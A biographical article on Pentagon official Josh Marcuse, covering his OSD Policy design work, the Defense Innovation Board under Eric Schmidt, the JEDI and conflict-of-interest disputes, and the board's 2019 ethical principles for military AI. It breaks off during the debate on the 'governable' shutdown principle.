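# Josh Marcuse: career in Pentagon policy, at the Defense Innovation Board and at Google Public Sector

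## Education, first jobs and the Pentagon policy office, to 2016

Josh Marcuse is an American technology executive and former Pentagon official who works on defense strategy at Google Public Sector, the Google unit that sells cloud and AI services to US government bodies. From 2016 to 2020 he was the first executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, and managed its work on ethical principles for military AI. He spent years urging the US military to adopt the technology industry's methods, then joined one of the industry's largest companies. He came to both jobs as a specialist in how offices work, with no training in weapons or software.

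The Secretary of Defense, a civilian, directs the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) through a largely civilian staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD). Under secretaries head the main parts of OSD, which cover subjects such as policy, personnel and the budget. Marcuse worked first in OSD Policy, which prepares the defense strategy, reviews the war plans that military commanders write, and handles the department's dealings with foreign defense ministries and the White House.

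Marcuse later served a federal advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that an agency consults under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Such a committee is outside that chain of command, and the agency decides whether to follow its recommendations. The act requires a charter, a balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings. A government employee, called the designated federal officer, must approve each meeting.

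### Dartmouth and the first jobs

Marcuse graduated from Dartmouth College in 2004, as the college's Rockefeller Center confirms. Most of what is known about the next few years comes from a biography posted on his own nonprofit's website in March 2008 and preserved in *Joshua Marcuse*, an entry in Powerbase, a wiki on political networks. He had interned at the US Senate and at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research institute. His honors thesis on how well military aid to other countries works against terrorism won the Chase Peace Prize.

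His first job was at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization, where he was a research associate in Washington on defense, transatlantic relations and trade. By March 2008 he had moved to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, where his clients were in the Department of Defense. He also worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), probably starting between 2008 and 2012. The 2008 text does not mention CSIS, and CSIS's *Joshua Marcuse* puts his time there before the Pentagon without giving years. Later biographies do not establish the order, because they list the employers differently. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Joshua Marcuse photo and bio*, from 2018, lists Booz Allen first, while *Josh Marcuse*, which the defense trade association NDIA used for a 2021 conference, lists CSIS first.

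Before 2018 he also earned a certificate from Georgetown University's business school in change management, the practice of getting an organization's staff to adopt new ways of working. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory biography also lists training as an executive coach with Gallup and as a design instructor with the LUMA Institute, a design-training firm. These are professional qualifications, and his biographies list no degree from anywhere but Dartmouth.

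Speaking in June 2022 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Young Professionals Briefing Series*, Marcuse recalled that people at the Pentagon took him for a company founder, a venture capitalist, a programmer or an AI researcher, but he was none of these. He described himself as "really just, like, a liberal arts major" who cared about the subject and liked communicating about it. When a budget question came up, he deferred to the other panelist as "an actual defense expert" and said he was not one himself, but he still answered the question.

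### Young Professionals in Foreign Policy

In 2004, the year of his degree, Marcuse began holding informal meetings in Washington where recent graduates discussed foreign affairs. Within four months his email list had more than 500 names, according to Cliffipedia's *Joshua Marcuse*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. Its source for this is a 2013 post on GovLoop, a website for government employees. The meetings became Young Professionals in Foreign Policy (YPFP), a nonpartisan, nonprofit membership group that runs talks, career workshops and a writing program.

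The published figures for YPFP's size all come from YPFP itself. A September 2012 press release, Diplomatic Courier's *Top 99 Foreign Policy Leaders Under 33* (2012), gave 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, with over 100 volunteers and branches in Washington, New York, London and Brussels. YPFP's *Joshua J. Marcuse*, a biography from his first years at Google, gives more than 20,000 people in 80 countries. YPFP's *About Us* gives the same figure as the total since 2004 and separately lists "3000+ Global Members". The 20,000 is therefore probably everyone who has ever taken part, and the 3,000 is probably the current membership, which costs $45 a year.

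By September 2012, when Marcuse appears to have started at the Pentagon, he had handed over the presidency to Gary Barnabo but stayed on as chairman. He told the 2022 audience that he had always worked in at least two of the three sectors (government, business and nonprofits) at once, and recommended this to anyone who wanted to advance faster.

### The design practice in OSD Policy

Cliffipedia dates his post as senior adviser for policy innovation from September 2012 to August 2016, without a citation for the months. NextGen's *Joshua J. Marcuse*, a 2015 profile of him as an award finalist, describes his portfolio as leadership development and learning, organizational change, and "policy innovation", by which he meant the way officials make policy rather than new policies themselves. According to the YPFP biography, he set up the office's Leadership & Organizational Development team.

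Marcuse's design work began with a course in human-centered design at the innovation lab of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human-resources agency. With a colleague, Abby Wilson, he adapted the material into courses for OSD Policy, ran several pilots, and then started what became the OSD Policy Design & Innovation Practice. As a coach, he helped managers work through the problems they brought him but did not prescribe answers.

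Human-centered design, or design thinking, starts from the people who will use a product. In *User-Focused Innovation in the Federal Government*, a guide for federal employees, Peña and Behrens (2019) describe researching those users thoroughly before building anything, then repeatedly building and revising. They recommend the method when nobody yet has a good idea of the solution.

One official usually drafts a Pentagon policy paper, superiors edit it, and other offices see it late, when they can still object to the wording but hardly to the premise. Marcuse urged the people in his classes to reorder those steps so that collaboration came early. He told NextGen that a changed sequence can "bake collaboration right into the process". Combined with the general method, his advice is roughly as follows. The drafters first find out who will rely on the paper and what decision that person faces.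 They then gather people from the offices with a stake in it, including people who would normally never work together, and settle what the problem is before anyone proposes an answer. Next they make a rough version that is easy to discard and test it on its intended readers to see which assumptions fail. They revise it and test it again before formal drafting and approval begin.

A workshop can show whether a memo makes sense to the official who has to act on it, but not whether a plan to deter an adversary will work. Peña and Behrens themselves caution that user-centered methods do not suit every goal, citing the investor Marc Andreessen's point that a rocket has to reach space on the first try.

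It is unknown how far the practice changed any real document. According to the profile, Marcuse was designing courses with the Navy and Air Force and opening talks with the Army and Marine Corps, but it gives no attendance figures and names no policy paper that changed as a result. No biography of him, early or late, mentions him helping to write a defense strategy, a regional policy or a review of war plans. Everything on record from these years concerns how the office operated. Nothing documented for OSD Policy is comparable to the work of a team at the federal Medicare agency that set out in 2015 to use human-centered design while writing the rules of a new program. A case study of that team from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the idea as completely foreign to government at the time.

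The profile's praise also calls for some caution. Its warmest lines, on his energy and his gift for collaboration, come from Ainsley Browne, the Defense Department colleague who nominated him for the award. Marcuse was also then an adviser to Young Government Leaders, which organized the 2015 NextGen summit with GovLoop. Browne's description is still useful evidence of his daily work, because she singled out professional development and personnel initiatives for the office's youngest staff.

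### Force of the Future

In 2015 the department assigned him to a much larger attempt at organizational change. Ash Carter, who became Secretary of Defense that February, wanted to overhaul the way the military recruits, promotes and keeps its people, and he gave the job to Brad Carson, his acting under secretary for personnel and readiness. Carson's task force was named Force of the Future. (The YPFP biography dates Marcuse's work on it to 2011, which must be a slip: Carter was not yet secretary, and the same text has Marcuse entering the department in 2012.)

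The team produced hundreds of proposals in four months. The boldest concerned the "up-or-out" rule, under which officers who miss promotion must eventually leave. Carson's staff wanted to let some of them remain as permanent specialists, to base promotion more on experience than on time served, and to send more people to civilian graduate schools and on tours in industry. Carter included little of this in his first announcement, in November 2015, which offered internships, exit surveys, an office for personnel data and a study of recruiting.

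Two analysts explained the retreat differently in CSIS's *The "Force of the Future"* (2015). Todd Harrison blamed senior officers, who had risen through the existing system and saw little wrong with it, and a secretary who chose not to fight them. Mark Cancian thought the reformers had failed to make their case. They had stories of good people leaving but no data showing that those who left were better than those who stayed, and the reported cost was above $1 billion a year while Congress had capped the defense budget.

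The initiative also met hostility in Congress. At a hearing in February 2016, Senator John McCain, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, called it "an outrageous waste of official time and resources" (Defense One, *Why Is The Pentagon's Personnel-Reform Chief Stepping Down?*, 2016). Carson resigned the next month, and his senior adviser Morgan Plummer left with him (Military Times, *Pentagon's top personnel official resigns*, 2016). The Washington Examiner reported that Carson denied McCain had driven him out and said that he was tired and the work was done. Carter announced further measures that June.

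Congress later wrote several of the abandoned ideas, including changes to up-or-out, into the defense authorization act for 2019. In *You Don't Get to the NDAA Personnel Reforms Without Force of the Future*, Carson (2018) argued that the law vindicated his effort, which three writers from the Bipartisan Policy Center had called a failure. He was defending his own record, and he overstates how new the ideas were. He writes that nobody in the department was talking about such reform beforehand, yet he also credits David Lyle, an Army colonel who had argued for it in print for years. He is more persuasive in his narrower claim that a Secretary of Defense formally asked Congress for these powers in 2016 and that Congress granted many of them two years later.

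Marcuse's contribution is not recorded. His assignment to the task force is well documented, and later biographies list a role in the personnel office, but none links him to a particular proposal. Carson does not mention him.

### The Defense Entrepreneurs Forum and other networks

Carson shared the credit with one outside group, the members of the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum, many of them junior officers frustrated with the personnel system. The forum is a nonprofit with no official tie to the department. It grew out of Disruptive Thinkers, a network that Navy pilot Ben Kohlmann founded for military people with unorthodox ideas. It held its first conference at the University of Chicago's business school in October 2013, during a government shutdown.

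That month the forum's founders argued in *Why the Defense Entrepreneurs Forum Matters* (Jacobsen, Finney and Kohlmann, 2013) that large hierarchies rarely produce disruptive ideas, so officers need an informal place to try them out and a route to superiors who can act on them. At the first meeting, two Air Force nurses proposed a way for nurse supervisors to keep up their bedside skills, and a Navy lieutenant showed an app to keep service members at risk of suicide in touch with counselors. The forum has since added local groups, called Agoras, and smaller regional events.

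Marcuse was not one of the founders. Small Wars Journal's *The DEF2013 Board* describes a board of junior officers who had met through social media. The earliest record of him at the forum is from its November 2015 conference in Chicago, where he and Pete Daly, a retired vice admiral who ran the US Naval Institute, led a session titled "DEF Consultancy". The only account of the session is in a blog post, *DEF 2015*, where Safranski (2015) lists it among the talks he was sorry to miss. The YPFP biography lists Marcuse as a member of the forum's board by about 2020. The 2021 NDIA biography is less specific and includes the forum among six organizations that he served as "an advisor or board member". No source credits him with a particular decision or program there.

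The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made Marcuse a Next Generation National Security Fellow in 2015, as CNAS's *Joshua Marcuse* confirms. After leaving OSD Policy for the Defense Innovation Board, he set up a Federal Innovation Council at the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, and co-chaired it from 2017 to 2019. The Federal Innovator Network dates from the same period. A later biography, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Joshua Marcuse*, names him as its founder. His Wikipedia article treats the network as a separate nonprofit, but the 2021 biography places it inside the Partnership.

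## Running the Defense Innovation Board under Eric Schmidt, 2016 to 2020

In March 2016 Ash Carter announced the Defense Innovation Board, which would tell the Pentagon how technology companies work. That July, Marcuse and the board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, travelled together to Special Operations Command in Tampa, according to The New York Times' *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’* (2020). Cliffipedia lists Marcuse in OSD Policy until August, so that job probably overlapped with his work for the board. He ran the board's staff until early 2020.

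### Carter's purpose and the members

Carter believed that the military, once a center of innovation, had fallen behind companies such as Google and Facebook in software. He said at a breakfast in Seattle that the board would advise him and his successors on making better use of innovation, "including by changing ourselves", according to ASMC, a society of military comptrollers. His model was the Defense Business Board, which already advised the Pentagon on business practices. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), listed subjects familiar to software companies, such as rapid prototyping and cloud applications, and barred the board from discussing military operations or strategy.

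That bar did not last long. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), from a July session in California, record members planning to advise on the new National Defense Strategy. Marcuse added that they might apply their knowledge of technology to war games and the department's planning scenarios. He hoped they would work with the strategy staffs in the Office of the Secretary of Defense as well as the task force writing the strategy.

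Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the New York Times that he first turned Carter down because he was busy and had no military background. After he accepted, he and Carter chose the other members together. *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations* (Ferdinando, 2017) lists 15 members, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led Special Operations Command. Less famous members did much of the work at public meetings: Michael McQuade of the defense contractor United Technologies, the Caltech engineer Richard Murray, the Google vice president Milo Medin, and Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic-technology nonprofit Code for America. All members served unpaid.

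The Department of Defense's *Charter* (2016), dated April, budgeted about $600,000 a year and one full-time post for the board. By December the department's *Amended Charter* (2016) allowed $1.5 million and seven posts.

### From a base visit to a decision

Recommendations usually began with travel. Schmidt went to about 100 bases, and other members visited laboratories, headquarters and ships. Staff and members then shared the research and writing. In the transcript attached to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), McQuade credits staff member Schuyler Moore with leading a project to digitize a military archive of 55 million pathology slides. At the same meeting, another member names Pahlka as an author of a paper on hiring.

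A draft then went to a subcommittee, chiefly the one on science and technology or the one on workforce and culture. Subcommittees could not advise the department directly. The Defense Business Board's *DBB Subcommittees* sets out this rule for that older board, which operates under the same federal law. A subcommittee reports only to the full board, which must deliberate in an open meeting.

The twelfth recommendation, on collecting and sharing military data, took six months to pass through these steps. Members introduced it in January 2017 and debated it in April. The subcommittee then rewrote it to define the problem more clearly, compare the department with private companies and propose a course of action. In July, Schmidt asked where the text dealt with data locked in separate offices. Murray answered that one military service could start by connecting its own records, such as those on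 logistics. Marcuse opened the vote at Schmidt's request, and the members approved the text unanimously.

The board's advice then went to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense, who "may act upon" it under the charter. Marcuse's office followed up and reported back at public meetings.

### The meeting of October 31, 2019

The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), from a three-hour session at Georgetown University, show the division of labor most clearly. Colleen Laughlin, the designated federal officer, opened the session with a reminder of the laws on advisory committees and open meetings. Her post was supervisory, and the board's *Charter* (2020) requires that officer to attend every board and subcommittee meeting from start to finish. Marcuse, whom the minutes list among the non-voting staff, introduced the members and explained the agenda. He then gave the floor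 to Schmidt, who led the discussion and called the votes as chairman.

Twelve members took part, five of them by telephone. They presented and debated six proposals, on technical workers, an "AI ready" force, military communications, network security, access to software source code, and AI ethics principles. The ethics principles had the longest slot, half an hour. All six passed unanimously.

Marcuse spoke again near the end of the meeting, briefing the members on what the department had done with earlier advice. Jeff Boleng, an official working on software, covered that part of the briefing. Marcuse then moderated the public comments, which were limited to two minutes per speaker. Members were not allowed to reply, even when one commenter called the Pentagon's outreach offices "innovation theater". Marcuse adjourned the meeting at noon with Laughlin's agreement.

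Parts of these minutes are in the future tense, evidently left over from a script, so they are better evidence of each person's assigned role than of what anyone said. The unanimity is also typical. The minutes of July 2017, October 2019 and March 2020 record ten votes in total, with no dissent. The members either settled their differences before the meetings or had few to settle.

Much of Marcuse's work took place between board meetings. In March 2020, when Marcuse was about to leave, Schmidt told the audience that Marcuse's talent had turned out to be "building political support within the bureaucracy", which took countless meetings, and that he had used the same methods on Congress. Schmidt said this left him free to rail against the bureaucracy. His praise was specific and fits both Marcuse's background in organizational change and Marcuse's 2018 description of innovation as "a human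 process", though farewell speeches tend to flatter.

### The first recommendations

Board members offered their first advice, 11 interim recommendations, on October 5, 2016. Three weeks later, Secretary Carter said he would carry out three of them (Pellerin, 2016, *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board*). He would recruit more computer scientists, fund machine learning through prizes and a "virtual center of excellence", and appoint a chief innovation officer. The board did not formally vote on the final texts until January 9, 2017, when Marcuse pointed out that Carter's staff had already begun working out how to implement the three.

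By then Carter had days left in office. The chief innovation officer was meant to connect people already trying new methods across the department and to run competitions and classes for them, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017). In July 2017 Marcuse announced that Carter's successor, James Mattis, had passed the question to his deputy. He added that others were already doing such work, citing a three-day Navy course in design thinking. A training course is a weak substitute for a senior adviser to the Secretary, and the board's progress report of March 2020 does not mention the post.

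The machine-learning proposal fared better. The deputy secretary asked the board for a more detailed plan, and in 2018 the department opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Schmidt later said the center had depended on much preparatory work, and he cited it as an example of Marcuse's strategy for change inside the department.

A visit to an air base in Qatar in October 2016 led to a quicker result. Board members found officers using a whiteboard and a spreadsheet to schedule the 40 to 50 tanker planes that refueled 250 to 300 fighters. Raj Shah, head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, then called Enrique Oti, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, who brought together six Air Force programmers and the company Pivotal Labs. They had a working program within 120 days for about $1.5 million. Oti told the July 2017 meeting that the program paid for itself in seven days, because better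 routes needed fewer tanker flights, which cost about $200,000 each. On those figures, it saved roughly one flight a day.

The project grew into Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. In *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, his personal testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Schmidt (2018) called it one of the department's most promising efforts and noted that most of its airmen were on temporary assignment because the unit had no permanent posts. The board had spotted the problem and publicized the solution, but Oti's team and Shah's office did the work.

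It is also unclear how much credit the board deserves for the other progress it claimed. Its 2020 update included an Air Force plan to spend $9 billion on digital and cloud systems and an Army plan for sensor-equipped goggles. Laughlin introduced these as actions "relevant to" the recommendations, without saying the board had caused them. That May, The New York Times concluded that the department had adopted few of the recommendations Schmidt had helped produce.

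### The software study

The board's most detailed work on a subject other than AI was a study of how the department buys and develops software, which Congress ordered in the defense authorization act for 2018. McQuade and Murray led the study, and Medin and Pahlka were among the contributors. Its 2019 report, *Software Is Never Done*, took its title from its main argument.

The Pentagon's buying rules suit hardware. Officials write detailed requirements, hold a competition, buy a finished product and then maintain it. Software needs new features and security fixes for as long as anyone uses it, so a process that treats each change as a new purchase leaves users with old and vulnerable code. Oti had told the board in 2017 that the department took 105 months on average to deploy a program.

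Budget rules make it harder to improve software continuously. Congress gives the department separate funds for research, procurement and operations, known as "colors of money", and officials may spend each only on its own purpose. A software team, however, may develop, buy and maintain a program in the same week. Murray explained that under these rules an official can reject a useful change because it counts as a new feature, which needs its own requirements and a new competition. The study proposed a separate acquisition pathway and a single budget category for software, so that a program could receive, say, $50 million a year for continuous improvement. Schmidt told Congress that such a system could still keep spending transparent, though he did not explain how the controls would work.

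In March 2020 the board reviewed the department's first steps, as Congress had asked. The law required the board to deliberate in public, and this was the scheduled meeting, so it had to approve its comments before the department finished its own report. Murray thought the direction was right but the work was only starting. When Schmidt asked whether the budget change would go through, Murray replied that he was not "reasonably confident that anything concrete will", but he trusted that Ellen Lord, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, wanted it.

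The department adopted the pathway, issuing interim rules in January 2020 and permanent ones that October. Congress accepted only part of the board's budget proposal, letting a small group of programs try the single category from fiscal year 2021 and keeping the old system for the rest.

### Proposals on the workforce

Members kept returning to the shortage of people who could write or judge software. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* reports that, before Schmidt gave up the Alphabet chairmanship in December 2017, they voted for a new career field in innovation, science and technology and for technology training for senior leaders. Pahlka had described the need that July, saying that a colonel making progress on software had to end his career to stay in the job because the promotion system expected him to move on. Force of the Future had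 tried to loosen this rule.

The board approved a broader set of hiring proposals, *Workforce Now*, in October 2019. By the next meeting, Congress had authorized, but not required, a new official to recruit and manage digital specialists. The members urged the Secretary to fill the post, wrote a job description and suggested the shorter title "Digital People Officer". They wanted to put the official in the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of engineers recruited from technology companies, but McQuade worried about how visible the post would be to the Secretary.

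Schmidt supported the plan but called it "whittling around the edges of the bureaucracy". He said the department had three million people and the board was discussing hundreds of recruits. He suggested a sixth service academy, for cyber specialists, whose graduates would owe several years of service. Pahlka agreed that the scale was too small but said recruits would also need jobs that used their skills. It is unclear whether the department appointed the officer.

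### Cloud computing and JEDI

One of the board's first recommendations was to make computing power and bandwidth abundant. In his 2018 testimony Schmidt went further, saying that a military without cloud computing across the whole organization "isn't serious about winning future conflicts". Cloud computing means renting storage and processing from a provider's data centers over a network. The department had 2,215 data centers of its own, according to *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by ProPublica and Fortune.

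Mattis ordered a plan for the move to cloud computing after visiting technology companies in August 2017. The plan led to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Chris Lynch, head of the Defense Digital Service, led the effort and wanted a single provider. He argued that one system would be cheaper to manage and would let programmers send a fix to the whole department at once. Critics inside the Pentagon objected that relying on one company would create a single point of weakness and shut out competitors. The board had argued for cloud computing in general, but Lynch's service and the contracting officials ran JEDI, and Marcuse has no documented role in it.

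Google withdrew from the bidding, saying the department should divide the work among several providers. Oracle sued, alleging that officials with ties to Amazon had tainted the process. The judge found that the allegations were enough to "raise eyebrows" but ruled for the government. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the department cancelled JEDI in July 2021. In December 2022 it divided the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department adopted the board's general advice on the cloud, though not through the contract originally meant to carry it out.

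### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Schmidt advised the Pentagon on technology while he chaired Alphabet, which wanted to sell technology to the Pentagon. He stepped down as chairman in December 2017 and left Alphabet's board in 2019, but still held $5.3 billion of its shares in 2020. Bandler and colleagues counted three Defense Innovation Board members who worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies.

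The law permits such ties on advisory committees, subject to ethics rules, and the designated federal officer must make sure members follow them. In 2017 that officer was Roma Laster, a former Marine. She became alarmed when, according to three people who spoke to the reporters, Mattis let Schmidt and the board travel anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Competing companies had no such access. In one briefing Schmidt asked which company supplied a project's cloud service. When he was told it was Amazon, he asked whether the staff had considered others. Laster recorded this as a "point of concern".

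When she asked how to apply the travel order, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, according to the grievance she later filed. She said her boss told her that Schmidt was a billionaire who would never accept "pushback, warnings or limits", and that she was ordered not to speak to him again.

The Pentagon's news service had listed Bezos as a board member in January, but he had never completed the background check for a security clearance. Department employees nevertheless arranged for Mattis to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters that August. On August 8 Laster warned Mattis's chief of staff, and officials canceled the ceremony hours before it was due. Bezos and Mattis still met that day, and Amazon executives made the case for the company's cloud service. Amazon said that officials had told it Bezos needed no clearance and that it had supplied everything they requested.

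The department removed Laster from the board's work in November 2017 and rejected her grievance, though she kept a job at the Pentagon. A former official told the reporters that she lost the post because she insisted on the rules. Michael Bayer, who had chaired another Pentagon board she worked on, praised her character. A supporter of the technology companies saw the episode as a bureaucracy using rules to slow change.

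The Pentagon denied that Mattis had widened Schmidt's access and said he had "no more and no less" than under Carter. Mattis's former press secretary said all members had full access because the job required it. Both disputed when the access began, but not that an executive of a potential supplier had it, which was Laster's main objection. No investigation on record has found that Schmidt broke a rule or steered a contract to Google, and any technical adviser might ask his question about cloud providers.

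The ProPublica and Fortune investigation never names Marcuse. It mentions board staff and Laster's boss without naming them, and gives no basis for identifying him as any of them. A New York Times report in May 2020 quoted him as saying that Schmidt had been "scrupulous and diligent" in avoiding conflicts. His judgment carries some weight because he had observed Schmidt closely for four years, but he was defending his former chairman and a board he had run, and by then he worked at Google, the company at issue.

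Marcuse was also the New York Times's source for the statement that Laster filed a complaint about Schmidt in 2016. That date is hard to reconcile with the earlier investigation, which placed her clash with Schmidt after an order from Mattis, who took office in January 2017. Either she complained before that clash or the year is wrong. Laster did not respond to the newspaper.

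## Military AI and the ethics principles, 2018 to 2020

The Defense Innovation Board was still studying how the Pentagon buys software when protests by Google employees led the department to ask the board for a set of ethical principles for military AI. Marcuse managed the ethics study, and through 2018 and early 2019 he explained in public why the military needed such principles.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

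Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to tag objects in drone video so that intelligence analysts can find possible targets faster. The software did not select targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom that interviewed Marcuse and other officials in late 2018. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, in *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*, put Google's contract at $9 million. Google's executives had told employees little about the work, and many employees saw it as a step towards automated killing.

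In April 2018 Google employees petitioned the company to stop. The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures early that month, while Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, gives about 4,000, probably because people kept signing. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published its own principles, which ruled out work on weapons.

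A June 28 memo to about 50 defense officials warned that the Pentagon had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and had to win over the experts it needed. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) confirms that the department asked the board in July to propose ethical principles for AI. Klare's explanation is that Pentagon leaders feared more refusals like Google's and wanted to show that they took ethics seriously. This fits the timing better than the board's later explanation, which tied its work to the defense authorization act for 2019. The act required a senior official to develop ethical policies for AI, but it became law in August 2018, after the department had made its request.

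### Marcuse's argument

Marcuse spoke at Defense One's Tech Summit after Google's announcement, probably later that June. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, he said the United States and its allies would have to defend democracy against countries that "see the world very differently". He said those countries would use AI in war, and he did not want "to show up with a dumb weapon on a smart battlefield". He urged his listeners to look beyond how the military would use one particular weapon and ask how democracies would use AI to compete.

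But the Google engineers had objected to one particular system. Someone can accept that democracies need military AI and still refuse to write software that helps find people to strike. The principles the board eventually wrote also require judging each system separately, because each must have a defined use and be tested within that use.

In late January 2019, Marcuse told a Defense One forum that Americans who understand AI have the right not to build it for the military. Without "an ethics-first approach", he said, "we will lose". The law firm Holland & Knight's *Caught in the Middle With AI* takes the quotation from the trade publication C4ISRNET. Pentagon officials contrasted this right with the situation in China, which can order its experts to work on military problems.

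The evidence that the military would lose without these engineers is mixed, and Google's refusal was more likely to worsen the Pentagon's AI than to stop it. Ignatius reported that opposition from some of Google's top engineers was the main reason the company withdrew, so a few people had a lot of leverage. But more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over the work. Chris Lynch of the Defense Digital Service said the department would go ahead with less capable people if it had to, though he warned that their mistakes might endanger troops.

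In about December 2018, Marcuse told the Center for Public Integrity that to earn the engineers' trust, the Defense Department had to examine itself and "impose some constraints on what we will do, on what we won't do". He said it owed them "a meaningful, verifiable commitment" that they could work for the military and feel they were "the good guys".

He was just as critical of the Pentagon's caution. At the Tech Summit he called putting off a new technology "a way of shipping risk from the cubicle to the foxhole", arguing that the delay protects officials from hard questions in Congress or a budget cut while soldiers go into battle without the technology.

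He was right that officials who delay do not face the consequences themselves. But badly tested AI also endangers soldiers, as well as civilians, whom his image leaves out. The Defense Innovation Board's own white paper, *AI Principles*, warned in October 2019 that researchers had not yet worked out how best to test newer forms of machine learning. It mentioned image classifiers that could not tell a turtle from a rifle. Serious constraints also take time to apply, and he does not explain in either account of his remarks how to weigh that delay against the danger of waiting.

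### Constraint or recruitment

It was unclear from the start whether the study was meant to restrain the military or to attract engineers. Ignatius wrote that the Pentagon had deliberately aimed it at engineers who disliked working with the military. The Center for Public Integrity reported a further motive, which arose from officials' discussions about whether to tell weapons designers more plainly that Pentagon policy allowed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Google protest halted those discussions, and the department's leaders decided to seek the board's support first.

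The policy, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define the phrase. Before the department buys a weapon that could start a deadly attack by itself, three senior officials must review it. As of late 2018, they had never done such a review.

Marcuse said in the same interview that he did not think the board would try to change this policy, and it did not. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* notes that the board called human judgment "a standard to continue using" and did not make it more precise. The commitment he wanted to offer engineers was therefore never likely to include a new limit on autonomous weapons, one of the critics' main concerns.

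Marcuse wanted critics to take part because he thought they would make the debate more robust. He said their concerns were "really valid and legitimate" because the department has legal authority to invade people's privacy, commit violence and wage war. In its announcement, the board promised to include "AI skeptics, DoD critics" and engineers who had never worked with the department.

Critics had some effect on the principles, though it is hard to measure. The Arms Control Association, which published Klare's article, asked for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. The final principles mention automated shutdown, but no source credits the association with the wording. Other critics wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons. The white paper mentions them in a footnote and refers readers to an appendix on the law of war.

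### How the study worked

The project became public in October 2018, when Harris (2018) reported in *Defense Innovation Board to Establish AI Ethical Practices; Joshua Marcuse Quoted* that the department would seek the board's help with guidelines. Officials expected the work to take about nine months.

In early 2019 Pentagon officials met about a dozen AI experts at Harvard, some of them strong critics of US military actions. They discussed privacy, who should answer for what an AI system does, and the trade-off between an algorithm's power and how well its results can be explained. Ignatius called the meeting public, but he relied on a participant for his account. He also reported plans for similar gatherings at Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. The Harvard meeting was probably one of the three closed-door expert sessions that Klare describes.

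The board also held two public listening sessions and took comments online. An informal working group inside the department, which included representatives of partner countries, met 13 times. Staff and members ran two practical exercises with defense officials to try out the ideas. The Department of Defense says the board interviewed more than 100 people, while the board's white paper refers only to "dozens" of research interviews.

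Accounts of the study's length differ because they start from different dates. The board's "12-month" process ran from the public launch in October 2018 to the vote in October 2019. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Klare both gave 15 months, counting from the request in July 2018.

As executive director, Marcuse was responsible for running this process. McQuade presented the principles on October 31, 2019, and led the members' discussion. The Defense Innovation Board minutes record nothing from Marcuse on that item. He can fairly be credited with leading the staff work, but no available record shows that he wrote or shaped a particular principle.

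### The five principles

The board defined AI broadly, as a range of information-processing techniques that includes both older rule-based programs and machine learning. By that definition, the department had used AI for 40 years under its existing ethical rules and the law of war. The board therefore offered its principles to supplement those rules on questions they might not cover.

The table shows what the board asked for and the main changes the department made when it adopted the principles in February 2020.

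| Principle | What the board asked for | What the department changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI | Names department personnel, adds "care" and drops "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Replaces "avoid" with "minimize" and drops the mention of harm |
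| Traceable | Technical experts understand how systems work and can audit their methods, data sources and documentation | Replaces "technical experts" with "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | Each system has a defined domain of use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness throughout its life | Replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness" |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic control can shut down those that misbehave | Drops "human or automated" and the mention of escalation |

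The equitable principle covers only *unintended* bias, since a weapon has to treat an enemy soldier differently from a civilian. The demand for testing throughout a system's life matters most for software that keeps learning after deployment, because it may pick up behavior that its testers never saw. According to the white paper, some principles may also override others depending on the context, which gives the officials who apply them considerable discretion.

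### The off switch

The members mostly debated the governable principle. Under the draft, AI systems had to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behaved in unintended ways, including by escalating a conflict. According to Klare, some members thought this left too much to chance. According to the minutes, the seven main speakers included Schmidt, McQuade, the computer designer Danny Hillis and the roboticist Daniela Rus.

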